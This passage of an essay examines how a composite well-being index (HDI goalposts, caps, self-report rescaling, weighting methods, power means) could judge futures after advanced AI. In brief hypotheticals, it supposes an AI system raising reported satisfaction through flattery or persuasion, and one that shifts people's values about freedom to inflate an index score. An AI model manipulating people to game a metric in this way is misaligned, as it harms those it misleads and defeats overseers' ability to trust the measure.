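The published figure is 0.700, and rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the difference. UNDP's "high human development" category also starts at 0.700. Mukherjee (2026), in *India breaks into high human development league for the first time*, gives India's score for 2024 as 0.699, so an increase of 0.001 moved the country into that category. It ranked 127th in both years.

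Income gets different treatment from the other indicators. UNDP takes the natural logarithm of the country's income and of both goalposts before applying the formula:

$$\text{income score} = \frac{\ln(10{,}332) - \ln(100)}{\ln(75{,}000) - \ln(100)} \approx 0.701$$

On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of income adds the same amount, here about 0.105, whether it takes a country from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. UNDP justifies this by arguing that each additional dollar does less to expand what people can do. The argument is plausible, but the choice has a large effect. Without the logarithm, India's income score would be 0.137 and its overall index about 0.41. The index does not apply the same reasoning to life expectancy, where going from 80 to 81 years counts as much as going from 40 to 41.

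UNDP chose the goalposts for several kinds of reasons. The lower limit for life expectancy is 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower average. The upper limit of 85 is a target that UNDP calls realistic for many countries. The upper limit of 18 years for expected schooling corresponds to a master's degree in most countries, and the limit of 15 years for average schooling was the projected maximum for 2025. The minimum income is only $100 because official statistics miss much of what people in very poor economies produce for themselves. Each reason is sensible, but a country that scores 0.8 in both health and education is not necessarily equally close to the best possible result in both.

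UNDP has also changed the goalposts over time. Its *Human Development Report 1994* set them at 25 and 85 years for life expectancy and at $200 and $40,000 for income. In 2010 UNDP instead used the lowest and highest incomes observed between 1980 and 2010, which were $163 and $108,211 according to *New HDI 2010*, an explanatory document on that year's reform. Leaving aside changes in prices, India's $10,332 would score 0.64 between those limits instead of 0.70. Another drawback of observed extremes is that one country's record can lower every other country's score.

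A goalpost's real value can change even when its number stays the same. UNDP's *hdr2019 technical notes* (2019) put the income ceiling at $75,000 in 2011 dollars. The 2025 notes also put it at $75,000, but in 2021 dollars, which buy less, so a perfect income score has become somewhat easier to reach.

All these scores start from national averages. To take account of inequality within a country, UNDP publishes a second version of the index that multiplies each dimension score by 1 − *A*, where

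$$A = 1 - \frac{\text{geometric mean across people}}{\text{arithmetic mean across people}}$$

*A* is zero when everyone has the same amount and grows as the distribution becomes more unequal. For India, Mukherjee reports inequality of 15.1% in life expectancy, 36.9% in education and 36.1% in income, which together reduce the index from 0.700 to 0.490. This adjustment would matter a great deal in an AI future where a small group owned most of the computing power.

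### When a future goes off the scale

Some countries have already passed the upper goalposts. Life expectancy was above 85 in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino in 2023, and UNDP lists nine countries with incomes above $75,000. UNDP says income above $75,000 does not directly add to a country's index.

Türkiye's figures show that expected schooling is capped too. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) gives the country 19.8 expected years of schooling, above the limit of 18, and an HDI of 0.853. That HDI can be reproduced only by counting the 19.8 years as 18. Without the cap, it would be 0.871.

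These caps make little difference for today's countries, where the index has to measure small changes. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes the 0.001 rise in the global figure for 2025 as the slowest progress on record outside the pandemic years. But Iceland, which leads the latest ranking, already scores 0.975, so no future, however good, could score more than 0.025 above present-day Iceland.

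Now take a world with a life expectancy of 150 years and an income of $750,000 per head. With the caps, it scores 1 for health and 1 for income, exactly like a world with 85 years and $75,000. The first world has ten times the income and 65 more years of life per person, and the index treats the two as equals. Removing the caps gives

$$\frac{150 - 20}{85 - 20} = 2.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln(750{,}000) - \ln(100)}{\ln(75{,}000) - \ln(100)} \approx 1.35$$

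The uncapped index separates the two worlds, but extreme values can now dominate it. Income has a limited effect because it is scored on a logarithmic scale, so even a trillion dollars per head would score only about 3.5. Life expectancy is scored on a linear scale, and 1,000 years would score 15. In a plain average of four dimensions, a society with that lifespan, a score of 1 for abundance and 0 for both purpose and freedom would get about 4, compared with 1 for a society that reached the upper goalpost on every dimension.

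The same effect can occur in the invented example. Suppose its health scores come from life expectancy, with goalposts of 20 and 85 years. The 0.9 for Shared abundance then means 78.5 years. If scores are capped at 1.0, the 1.0 for Comfort without freedom could mean 85 years or 150, and the plain averages are 0.85 for Shared abundance and 0.64 for Comfort without freedom. If people in Comfort without freedom live to 150 and the builder removes the cap, its health score becomes 2.0 and its average rises to 0.89. A society whose people have almost no say over their lives then scores higher than one that does well on everything, purely because its people live so long.

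A cap is defensible if the question is whether people have enough of everything, because it stops a surplus of health or money from hiding a shortage elsewhere. It also suits the definition of utopia given earlier, but not Moorhouse and MacAskill's more demanding eutopia, because the differences between very good futures may all lie above the upper goalpost.

### What an 8 out of 10 means

Self-reports also have a ceiling, since a person who answers 10 out of 10 on a life-satisfaction question cannot give a higher answer when her life improves. People may change what they mean by the numbers too, which researchers call rescaling. Suppose a woman's life becomes 50% better, and so does the best life she can imagine. Her life is still the same fraction of the best one, so she answers 8 both times.

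Rescaling might explain why reported happiness in the United States has hardly risen over decades of economic growth, a puzzle named after the economist Richard Easterlin, who described it in 1974. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2025) looked for evidence in old American surveys that asked people to rate both their present life and their life some years earlier. Suppose people rated their lives 6.5 on average in 1965, and in 1970 they again said 6.5 but rated their life five years earlier at 5.9. The two current ratings suggest no change, but the comparison people made in 1970 suggests an improvement of 0.6. Prati and Senik use such gaps to estimate how far the scale has stretched. After correcting for this, they find that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, in line with GDP, health and education. They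 also think rescaling can explain why Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction as before the war.

The method relies on memory, which the same two researchers had earlier given reasons to distrust. Their paper *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) used surveys of more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France to compare what people remembered about their past satisfaction with what they had said at the time. On average, people understated their past happiness and so exaggerated how much their lives had improved. Happy people overstated their progress, and unhappy people overstated their decline. A gap between an old answer and a later memory of it can therefore come from a stretched scale or a faulty memory, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which.

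People's later actions are evidence that their numerical ratings have a consistent meaning. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades, with about 700,000 observations. People who gave low ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave later. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a one-point difference in rating meant roughly the same change in the likelihood of leaving along most of the scale. A single rating also predicted these actions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person. These results would be hard to explain if people used the scale arbitrarily.

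Still, the result is weaker evidence against a slow drift that everybody shares. If a whole population gradually raised its standards, unhappy people could keep leaving their jobs more often than happy ones every year. A more direct test would be whether people who rated their jobs 4 resigned as often in the 2010s as in the 1990s, although changes in the labour market would complicate the comparison.

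These studies support using self-reports to compare people who live in similar conditions at about the same time. They give much less support to comparing a score of 8 today with an 8 after a transformation larger than any in the survey record, and any forecast of life satisfaction after advanced AI has to make that comparison. Rescaling could hide either improvement or decline. People who live to 150 might report no more satisfaction than people do now, and people in a declining society might report no less.

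### Getting used to bad conditions

Rescaling changes what people mean by an answer, whereas adaptation changes how they feel, so adaptation would show up even in honest answers on a stable scale. Somebody who loses the use of her legs may be miserable for a year, then find new activities and recover much of her former happiness. She would then be rating her mood accurately, but whether mood is all that matters is an open question.

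People adapt less completely than the popular idea of a "hedonic treadmill" suggests. Richard Lucas (2007) used two national panel surveys to study people who became disabled. The larger survey followed 679 of them for an average of about seven years before and seven years after. Their life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered little. The effects of good fortune can also last. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, though the effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Satisfaction questions can therefore detect lasting changes in a person's circumstances, at least when the circumstances of those around them have not changed in the same way.

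Long-standing deprivation is a harder case, and it was one of Sen's reasons for distrusting satisfaction as a measure. He often cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India at the time. The philosopher Jon Elster (1983) called a related process adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. When people stop wanting what they cannot have, a measure of satisfied wants improves even though they have gained nothing.

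In Comfort without freedom, this process could be almost complete. A generation that has never had a say over its own life may not miss it and may report high satisfaction with its freedom. If the builder bases the freedom score on these reports, the score could rise from 0.05 to 0.8 without any change in the society. But the builder cannot dismiss every contented answer from people in poor conditions as adaptation, because some really come to value a different life. It helps to ask whether they would still prefer that life if they knew the alternatives and could have them.

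AI systems could cause such changes on purpose or as a side effect. Suppose a system's task is to raise reported satisfaction. It could cure a woman's back pain, keep her in a good mood with constant flattering company, or persuade her that back pain is normal at her age. In each case her answer might go from 6 to 8. A hedonist could count all three as gains if she feels better for them, but on the objective list view only the cure clearly improves her life. Researchers could normally detect the influence by comparing users of the system with non-users, but they would lose that comparison once nearly everyone used it.

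### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to deal with the ceiling is to widen the goalposts. If the invented index's upper limit for life expectancy is set at 150, Comfort without freedom keeps its health score of 1.0 and Shared abundance drops from 0.9 to 0.45. Their plain averages become 0.64 and 0.74, so the better society still leads, but by 0.10 instead of 0.21. Differences between present-day countries also shrink, because each year of life adds half as much to the health score. Someone still has to guess the limit, and the problem returns if people later live to 300.

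An index builder can avoid guessing a maximum by using a curve that rises towards 1 without reaching it. For example, dividing life expectancy by life expectancy plus 40 gives 0.67 for 80 years, 0.79 for 150 and 0.96 for 1,000. Longer lives always score higher, and no lifespan can dominate the index. However, the weight given to the later centuries of a life then depends on the choice of 40, which few readers of the index would notice.

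To make self-reports comparable, survey researchers use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Each respondent rates these people on the same scale as herself. If one person rates a character with mild back pain at 5 and another rates him at 8, they are using the scale differently, and the researcher can correct their answers about their own lives. Gary King and colleagues (2004) tried this with a question about how much say people had in their government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had ruled for about seventy years. When the researchers used the vignettes to correct the answers, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

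Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to well-being, using calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in how about 3,350 online respondents used scales, and correcting for these differences changed some of the standard results.

Vignettes work only if people judge the characters by the standard they apply to themselves and all understand the descriptions in the same way. The second condition could fail across a large technological change, because someone who has never paid for anything may not understand worrying about the rent as a reader in 2026 does. Vignettes also don't correct for adaptation, since a widow who has truly stopped minding her poor health will rate both the character and herself sincerely.

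The remaining approach replaces ratings with choices between lives. Health economists ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given illness. If the answer is eight, a year with the illness scores 0.8. The method has no maximum score. If someone considers 30 years in a future society as good as 60 years of a good life today, a year there scores 2.

Such a choice requires people to imagine lives that nobody has lived. Even with familiar illnesses, patients often rate their condition as less bad than healthy people expect, so the index's builder has to decide whose choices count. A persuasive AI system could influence choices as easily as ratings. Choices between whole lives also weight the dimensions as well as putting them on a common scale, because a person who would give up 20 years of life to keep her freedom has already said how much freedom should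 count against health.

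## Setting the weights

With a weight of 0.25 on each dimension, "Comfort without freedom" scores 0.64 and today's world scores 0.55. Many people would find that result wrong, because it favours a society whose members have almost no say over their own lives. The obvious correction is to give freedom more weight. The builder then has to decide how much more weight to give it and on whose authority.

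When the index is a weighted arithmetic mean, the ratio between two weights is the trade-off rate between the two scores. If freedom has a weight of 0.4 and health 0.2, a gain of 0.2 in health makes up for a loss of 0.1 in freedom. Under other formulas, the rate also depends on the scores. *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* (Decancq and Lugo, 2008) gives an example with two people. Ann has a life expectancy of 90 years and an income of $1,000, while Bob has 50 years and $2,000. The paper divides each figure by the median, 80 years or $2,500, and takes a weighted average of the results. Ann leads by 0.76 to 0.71 with equal weights, but Bob leads by 0.76 to 0.58 when income has three quarters of the weight.

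Rankings based on real data can be just as sensitive to the weights. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study in which Becker and colleagues scored 329 US metropolitan areas on climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights, 134 of these areas could come first, and 59 could come either first or last.

### Weights from data

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, sort eight weighting methods into three groups. Data-driven methods calculate the weights from how people or countries score, normative methods base them on value judgements, and hybrid methods use both.

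Frequency weighting gives more weight to rarer deprivations, on the theory that people mind a lack more when most of their neighbours don't share it. In their 1988 poverty index, Desai and Shah set each weight according to the share of people who were not deprived. Conveniently, this means luxuries hardly count. In Decancq and Lugo's example, almost nobody has caviar for breakfast, so its weight is close to zero.

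In Comfort without freedom, the method would treat freedom as a luxury and give it little weight because so few people have it. Suppose each score is also the share of people who are not deprived in that dimension. The weights are then 0.39 for abundance, 0.39 for health, 0.20 for purpose and 0.02 for freedom. With these weights, the lack of freedom barely lowers the overall score for Comfort without freedom, which is 0.883, compared with 0.878 for Shared abundance.

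Statistical weighting usually relies on principal component analysis, which finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation between societies and uses its coefficients as weights. Index builders like it because it deals with double counting. But it gives little weight to a dimension that varies independently of the rest, and such dimensions are the main reason to use more than one dimension. The weights also change whenever new data are added, and sometimes they make no sense. In the example of Ann and Bob, Decancq and Lugo get weights of 0.71 for income and −0.71 for health, so a longer life would lower a person's score.

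A third method gives each society the weights that make it look best, so that nobody can complain that the weights are unfair. Plenty without purpose and Comfort without freedom would then both score 1.0, with all the weight on abundance, while Shared abundance would score 0.9. Index builders usually prevent this by setting a minimum weight for every dimension, but the choice of minimum can then decide which society ranks higher. With a minimum of 0.10, Plenty without purpose beats Shared abundance by 0.90 to 0.88, but with a minimum of 0.15 it loses by 0.85 to 0.87.

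Decancq and Lugo base their objection to all three methods on David Hume's 1740 argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Data on how common freedom is in a society, or how closely it tracks income, cannot by themselves determine how much freedom matters, because that is a value judgement. Supporters of data-driven weights can reply that the alternative is worse. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) counts arbitrary weights among the main drawbacks of composite indices, particularly when they come from the opinions of researchers or survey respondents. But choosing principal component analysis also involves a judgement about what should count, and that judgement is harder to see.

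### Weights from judgement

Equal weighting is the most common method, and the Human Development Index uses it. Some builders defend it by saying that the dimensions are equally important, others by saying that they have no basis for choosing other weights. The second defence fails because equal weights imply definite trade-offs. In the version of the Human Development Index that Decancq and Lugo examined, one more year of life expectancy counted for as much as nearly $7,000 of income per head in Belgium but only about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire, because the index took the logarithm of income. Few people would defend those figures if asked directly. Equal weighting also makes an index's results depend on how the builder divides up the list of dimensions, as the earlier example with six entries for abundance showed.

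Builders can also ask experts for weights. One technique is to have each expert divide a fixed number of points among the dimensions. Mascherini and Hoskins did this with 27 experts for an index of active citizenship and used the median answers. Another technique is to ask experts which of two dimensions matters more and by how much, then calculate the weights from all the comparisons. When Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to rate the components of the Human Development Index from 0 to 10, the average weights did not differ statistically from equal ones. This gives some support for the index's equal weights, but it only shows what development researchers think, and expertise in measuring poverty doesn't give anyone special authority on how much health is worth a loss of freedom.

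The last normative method takes weights from prices. Economists estimate what people will pay for a longer life, for example from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. They also estimate how much a year of schooling adds to earnings. The method has the advantage of using sacrifices people actually make, but Decancq and Lugo report Foster and Sen's objection that prices were never meant for comparing well-being. The method would also be hard to apply after advanced AI. If machines did all the dangerous jobs, there would be no extra wages for risk to observe, and a say in government has no market price.

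Anyone using a normative method has to decide whose judgement to use. People disagree about the good life, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no procedure for merging individual rankings into a social one can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Decancq and Lugo conclude that some people will always have their lives judged by values they don't hold, which is a form of paternalism.

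### Asking people directly

Stated-preference methods reduce the paternalism by asking the people whose lives the index describes. De Kruijk and Rutten used a household survey in the Maldives in which people ranked dimensions of their standard of living. With four dimensions, their formula gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from each person's first choice to their last. This is simple, but ranks don't show how strongly people feel. If a woman ranks freedom first, followed by abundance, health and purpose, her weights place Comfort without freedom above today's world, by 0.57 to 0.53, and she may strongly disagree with that order.

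The OECD's Better Life Index lets people set the weights themselves. Since its 2025 update, all eleven dimensions have started with a weight of 5, the midpoint of the scale, so each starts with one eleventh of the total. A user who raises civic engagement to 10 and leaves the rest at 5 gives it only a sixth of the total. To give it 0.37 of the total, she would also have to cut the other ten to about 1.7 each.

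*What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) analysed the weights that close to 130,000 users had chosen since 2011. Health, education and life satisfaction mattered most overall. Men gave more weight to income than women did, while women gave more to community and work-life balance. Education, jobs and civic engagement stood out in South America, and personal safety and work-life balance in Asia-Pacific.

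These users had chosen to visit a website about well-being, so they don't represent any population. The website also lets them raise every weight at once, so they can give one dimension a high weight without lowering another. Resce and Maynard (2018), in *What matters most to people around the world?*, looked for priorities on Twitter instead, but its users are also unrepresentative.

*What matters the most to people?* reports that, for nine of the eleven dimensions, users who filled in a longer questionnaire gave more weight to a dimension if they were more satisfied with it in their own lives. They may have arranged their lives around what they value, or they may have come to value what they have. The second explanation would make stated preferences a less reliable guide to weights in Comfort without freedom, where people have very little freedom and so might give it little weight.

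Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and co-authors developed a method that forces people to make trade-offs. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), they listed 136 aspects of well-being and asked roughly 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that improved different aspects. If someone finds one extra point of health about as attractive as two extra points of purpose, health gets twice the weight per point. The researchers estimated high weights for family, health, security, values and freedom, as well as for happiness and life satisfaction.

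Their *What Do People Want?* (2025) is much larger, with 3,358 online respondents making over a million choices among 126 aspects. Family well-being, financial security and health had the highest weights. Happiness and life satisfaction mattered less than their prominence in well-being research would suggest. Preferences varied much more within demographic groups than between them, so separate indices for men and women, or young and old, would not resolve the disagreement.

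This is probably the best available way to find out what people would trade, but the choices are hypothetical and the weights describe small changes from where people are now. Freedom falls from 0.5 in today's world to 0.05 in Comfort without freedom. A person might give up one point of freedom for one point of health and still refuse to give up 45 points of freedom for 45 points of health. For large changes, researchers would have to ask people to judge all the changes together.

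### Weights from life satisfaction

The remaining hybrid method does not ask people what they value. The builder collects data on people's life satisfaction and their circumstances, and uses a regression to estimate how much each circumstance contributes:

$$Y_i = \alpha_1 x_{1i} + \alpha_2 x_{2i} + \dots + \alpha_m x_{mi} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the satisfaction of person or country *i*, each *x* is a score on one dimension, and the *α*s become the weights. The last term, *ε<sub>i</sub>*, covers everything else, such as a cheerful temperament, and the builder leaves it out of the index.

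The Economist Intelligence Unit derived the weights for its 2005 quality-of-life index from data on life satisfaction. It regressed average life satisfaction in 74 countries on nine factors: income, health, political stability, family life, community life, climate, job security, political freedom and gender equality. These factors explained more than 80% of the differences between countries. The unit then used the results to predict life satisfaction in 111 countries, and these predictions formed the index, which ranked Ireland first.

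Health, income and political stability had the most influence in the regression. Political freedom came second to last, ahead of gender equality. Education had no effect once the other factors were included, so it got no weight, although it makes up a third of the Human Development Index. Education may still matter, because educated countries also tend to be rich and healthy, and a regression can't easily separate the effects of correlated factors.

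The approach also assumes that people want whatever raises their life satisfaction. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones tested this on 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, asking them to predict how happy and satisfied they would be at each one. The trade-offs implied by these predictions, such as between prestige and other features of the job, differed substantially from those implied by the students' actual rankings. In an earlier survey by the same economists, people sometimes said they would choose the option they expected to make them less happy, and a sense of purpose and control over their lives helped explain why. Weights from a satisfaction regression could therefore be too low for purpose and control, the two dimensions on which the invented futures differ most.

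Adaptation makes this worse. If people in Comfort without freedom have stopped missing their freedom, freedom will appear to contribute little to satisfaction in a regression that includes them.

### Stated weight and actual influence

A dimension can affect an index's results much more or less than its weight suggests. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to research, teaching and administration. If research scores vary much more than the other two, they almost entirely determine the overall results. If the dean rescales all three scores to have the same spread, but good teachers also tend to be good administrators, those two dimensions reinforce each other and research loses influence. With a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration, each has almost three times as much influence as research.

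Paruolo and colleagues measure this influence with the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E(y \mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)}$$

To calculate *S<sub>i</sub>*, one groups societies by their score on dimension *i*, averages the index *y* within each group, and divides the variance of these averages by the variance of the index across all societies. A result near 1 means the dimension alone nearly determines the index, and a result near 0 means it gives almost no information about the index. When the relationship between the dimension and the index is linear, *S<sub>i</sub>* is their squared correlation.

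In the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had half the weight of academic reputation but only about a quarter of its influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of the weight of income but nearly the same influence, because all the indicators rose and fell together. The most extreme case was the Sustainable Society Index, in which two of the five parts had the same weight but influences of 0.64 and 0.06. In four of the five indices tested, producing the intended influence would have required at least one negative weight.

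The invented example has the same problem. With equal weights, the squared correlations with the index across the four inhabited cases are 0.39 for abundance, 0.31 for health, 0.39 for freedom and 0.02 for purpose. Purpose has a quarter of the weight, yet a society's purpose score is almost no help in predicting its overall score. If we leave out the Plenty without purpose case, the squared correlation for purpose rises to 0.66.

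That jump is a reason to be careful with the measure. A dimension's influence depends on which societies are in the list, while the trade-off fixed by its weight does not. A builder who adjusted the weights until every dimension had equal influence would be deriving them from the data again, with the difficulty that Hume identified. The correlation ratio is more useful as a warning against telling people that purpose "counts for 25% of the ranking".

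### How far a ranking holds

Since no method produces the right weights, a builder can ask how much the weights would have to change before the ranking did. The simplest test changes one weight and splits the rest equally. If *f* is the weight of freedom, the other three dimensions get (1 − *f*)/3 each, and the scores are

$$\text{Comfort without freedom} = 0.833(1-f) + 0.05f$$

$$\text{Today's world} = 0.567(1-f) + 0.5f$$

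Today's world and Comfort without freedom score the same when freedom's weight, *f*, is about 0.37, and today's world ranks higher when *f* is above that. So someone who thinks today's world is better, and who weights the other three dimensions equally, has to give freedom more than about 0.37 of the total weight, which is about one and a half times an equal share. The same method gives two more thresholds. Comfort without freedom beats even Plenty without purpose if *f* is below 0.14, and Plenty without purpose beats Shared abundance if *f* is above 0.625.

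Changing one weight at a time can make a ranking look more secure than it is. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, vary all the weights at once. They assume that people can agree on minimum and maximum weights even if they can't agree on exact ones. They exclude the case in which one dimension gets all the weight, because that defeats the purpose of having several. The test is easy to carry out because a weighted mean changes linearly with the weights, so a future that scores higher than another at all the most unequal permitted weights also scores higher at all the weights between them. With four dimensions, a minimum of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.35, there are only six combinations to check, each with two dimensions at the maximum and two at the minimum.

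The table applies this test to the invented example, widening the limits around 0.25 until each lead disappears.

| Comparison | Lead with equal weights | Lead holds while every weight is between |
|---|---|---|
| Shared abundance over today's world | 0.30 | 0 and 1 |
| Plenty without purpose over today's world | 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.45 |
| Shared abundance over Comfort without freedom | 0.21 | 0.08 and 0.42 |
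| Shared abundance over Plenty without purpose | 0.10 | 0.125 and 0.375 |
| Plenty without purpose over Comfort without freedom | 0.11 | 0.16 and 0.34 |
| Comfort without freedom over today's world | 0.09 | 0.19 and 0.31 |

Comfort without freedom loses its lead over today's world once freedom and purpose each have a weight of about 0.31, well below the 0.37 required when only freedom's weight is raised. If the weights are limited to between 0.15 and 0.35, Shared abundance is still clearly the best of the four and Plenty without purpose still beats today's world, but whether Comfort without freedom ranks above or below those last two depends on the weights chosen.

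Present-day countries are easier to rank because their scores on different dimensions tend to be correlated. Decancq and Lugo cite work by Foster and colleagues showing that the exact weights matter less when the correlations are stronger. Advanced AI could break these correlations, and then the weights would matter more.

### Whose weights should count

Each of these methods needs data or opinions from somebody. To judge a society fifty or five hundred years away, the index's builder could use the values of people alive now, people who will live in that society, or people whose values AI has changed along the way.

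Using present people's weights is practical because they are the only people we can ask, and they make the decisions that the index is supposed to inform. They are also somewhat independent of the future being judged, since it hasn't shaped them yet. But their weights reflect present shortages. Financial security and health rank near the top in *What Do People Want?* partly because so many people lack them, and a society that had secured both might reasonably care more about something else. Present values may also be mistaken. Europeans in 1700 would probably have given piety a lot of weight and the freedom of women very little, and few people today would want to live by those weights.

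The people of the future have a strong claim to set the weights because the lives are theirs. The objection to paternalism applies to us choosing weights for them as much as to an expert choosing weights for a villager. But different futures contain people with different values, so there is no single group to consult. Suppose the people in Plenty without purpose give purpose a weight of 0.05 and split the rest equally among the other three dimensions. They will rank their own society above Shared abundance, by 0.90 to 0.86. If the people in Shared abundance weight all four dimensions equally, they will rank their own society first, by 0.85 to 0.75. Letting each population judge its own society therefore comes close to giving every society its most favourable weights.

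The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a similar problem within a single life in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person deciding whether to have children knows that parenthood may change what she values. Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted average of her values at different times. An index builder could average the weights of present and future people in the same way, but someone would then have to decide how much each group counts.

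Values that AI has influenced are harder to assess. Ignoring them all would be too strict, since parents, schools and advertisers already shape everyone's values. An AI system might also improve people's judgement by giving them accurate information, pointing out contradictions or describing lives they had never considered. But a system that can change people's values can also change the index. If it persuades people in Comfort without freedom to lower freedom's weight from 0.25 to 0.05, the society's score rises from 0.64 to 0.79, although nobody's life has improved. This could happen without the developers intending it if they had trained the system to raise the score.

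Whether people's new weights deserve respect depends on how the change came about. They do if people came to care less about freedom after hearing good arguments on both sides and would still endorse the change once they knew how the system had influenced them, but not if the system worked by flattery or by hiding the alternatives. This test is hard to apply when the same system supplies the information people would use to judge its influence. One safeguard is to record people's weights before a system comes into wide use and to publish scores with both the old and the new weights. A large gap between the two scores would not prove manipulation, but it would be a reason to investigate.

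The builder can also keep a range of weights wide enough to include all three groups, rather than choosing one. Decancq and Lugo see this as a way to avoid both deriving values from facts and imposing one person's values on another, though it leaves some societies unranked. In the invented example, Shared abundance ranks above today's world whatever the weights. It also ranks above Comfort without freedom whatever the weight on freedom, as long as the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally. People could act on these two results even if they disagreed about almost everything else.

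A range of weights is only useful if it has limits, though, and Seth and McGillivray assume that people have agreed on them. If the builder allows a weight of zero for freedom because some future population might not care about it, Comfort without freedom can beat Shared abundance. If the builder insists on a minimum, that population has to accept a value it rejects, but the minimum also limits how much anyone can gain by persuading people that freedom doesn't matter.

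## Combining the dimensions into one number

With equal weights and an arithmetic mean, Comfort without freedom scores 0.64 and today's world scores 0.55, because large leads on abundance and health outweigh an almost complete lack of freedom. A geometric mean with the same weights reverses the ranking, with today's world at 0.55 and Comfort without freedom at 0.40.

### One formula for the common averages

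The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all special cases of the weighted power mean, which Decancq and Lugo use as a common framework for comparing well-being indices. If *s<sub>j</sub>* is a society's normalised score on dimension *j* and the weights add up to 1, the formula is

$$M_\beta = \Big(\sum_j w_j \, s_j^{\beta}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

The builder chooses β, which sets how much a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. When β is 1, the formula is the weighted arithmetic mean.

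When β is 0, the exponent 1/β has no value, but the formula approaches the geometric mean as β gets close to 0. For a very small β, *s*<sup>β</sup> is approximately 1 + β ln *s*, so the sum in the brackets is approximately 1 + β Σ *w<sub>j</sub>* ln *s<sub>j</sub>*. Raising this to the power 1/β gives

$$M_0 = \exp\Big(\sum_j w_j \ln s_j\Big) = \prod_j s_j^{w_j}$$

As β becomes more negative, the result moves towards the lowest score. In Comfort without freedom, with β at −10, abundance and health each add 1 to the sum before weighting, purpose adds 1,024 and freedom adds about 10 trillion. The three scores other than freedom therefore hardly affect the result.

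The table gives the results for the invented example with equal weights.

| Case | Arithmetic mean (β = 1) | Geometric mean (β = 0) | Minimum (β → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Shared abundance | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Plenty without purpose | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Comfort without freedom | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Today's world rises from fourth to third to second as β falls. Its score barely changes, because it scores nearly the same on all four dimensions, while the scores of the lopsided societies drop. It overtakes Comfort without freedom when β drops below about 0.55 and Plenty without purpose below about −0.6. Shared abundance comes first for any β of 1 or less, since its score never falls below 0.80 and no other case rises above 0.75.

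The choice of β can also reverse a ranking of individuals. With equal weights and β = 1, Ann, who has the longer life, ranks above Bob, who has the higher income. When Decancq and Lugo lower β to 0.1 with the same weights, Bob ranks above Ann because his two scores are closer together.

### How the trade-off rate changes

Under the arithmetic mean, the trade-off rate between two dimensions is the ratio of their weights. To find the rate for any power mean, one first works out how much a small change in one score adds to the index:

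$$\frac{\partial M_\beta}{\partial s_j} = w_j \left(\frac{M_\beta}{s_j}\right)^{1-\beta}$$

Dividing this expression for freedom by the same expression for abundance gives the amount of abundance that makes up for each unit of freedom lost:

$$\text{trade-off rate} = \frac{w_{\text{freedom}}}{w_{\text{abundance}}} \left(\frac{s_{\text{abundance}}}{s_{\text{freedom}}}\right)^{1-\beta}$$

In Comfort without freedom, abundance is 1.0 and freedom is 0.05, so the ratio in the brackets is 20. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean gives a rate of 1. The geometric mean gives a rate of 20, so offsetting a loss of 0.001 in freedom takes 0.02 more abundance. The rate is about 4.5 if β is 0.5, and 400 if β is −1. In today's world, where both scores are 0.5, the rate is 1 for every β.

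These rates hold only for small changes. If the freedom score in "Comfort without freedom" fell by half, to 0.025, abundance would have to double to 2.0 to keep the geometric mean unchanged, which is impossible if scores stop at 1.

A single β also applies the same degree of compensation to every pair of dimensions. Someone might think that wealth can make up for much ill health but very little loss of freedom. Decancq and Lugo suggest combining the dimensions in stages, with a different β at each stage. For example, the builder could take the arithmetic mean of abundance and health, and then take the geometric mean of that result with purpose and freedom.

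Another option is to apply the formula to shortfalls, meaning the distance between each score and 1. UNDP did this in its former Human Poverty Indices, with β set at 3, so that a large shortfall counted for much more than several small ones. In the invented example, this gives combined shortfalls of 0.17 for Shared abundance, 0.46 for today's world, 0.50 for Plenty without purpose and 0.63 for Comfort without freedom. This ranks them in the same order as the minimum does, but every dimension has some effect.

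### The dispute over the Human Development Index

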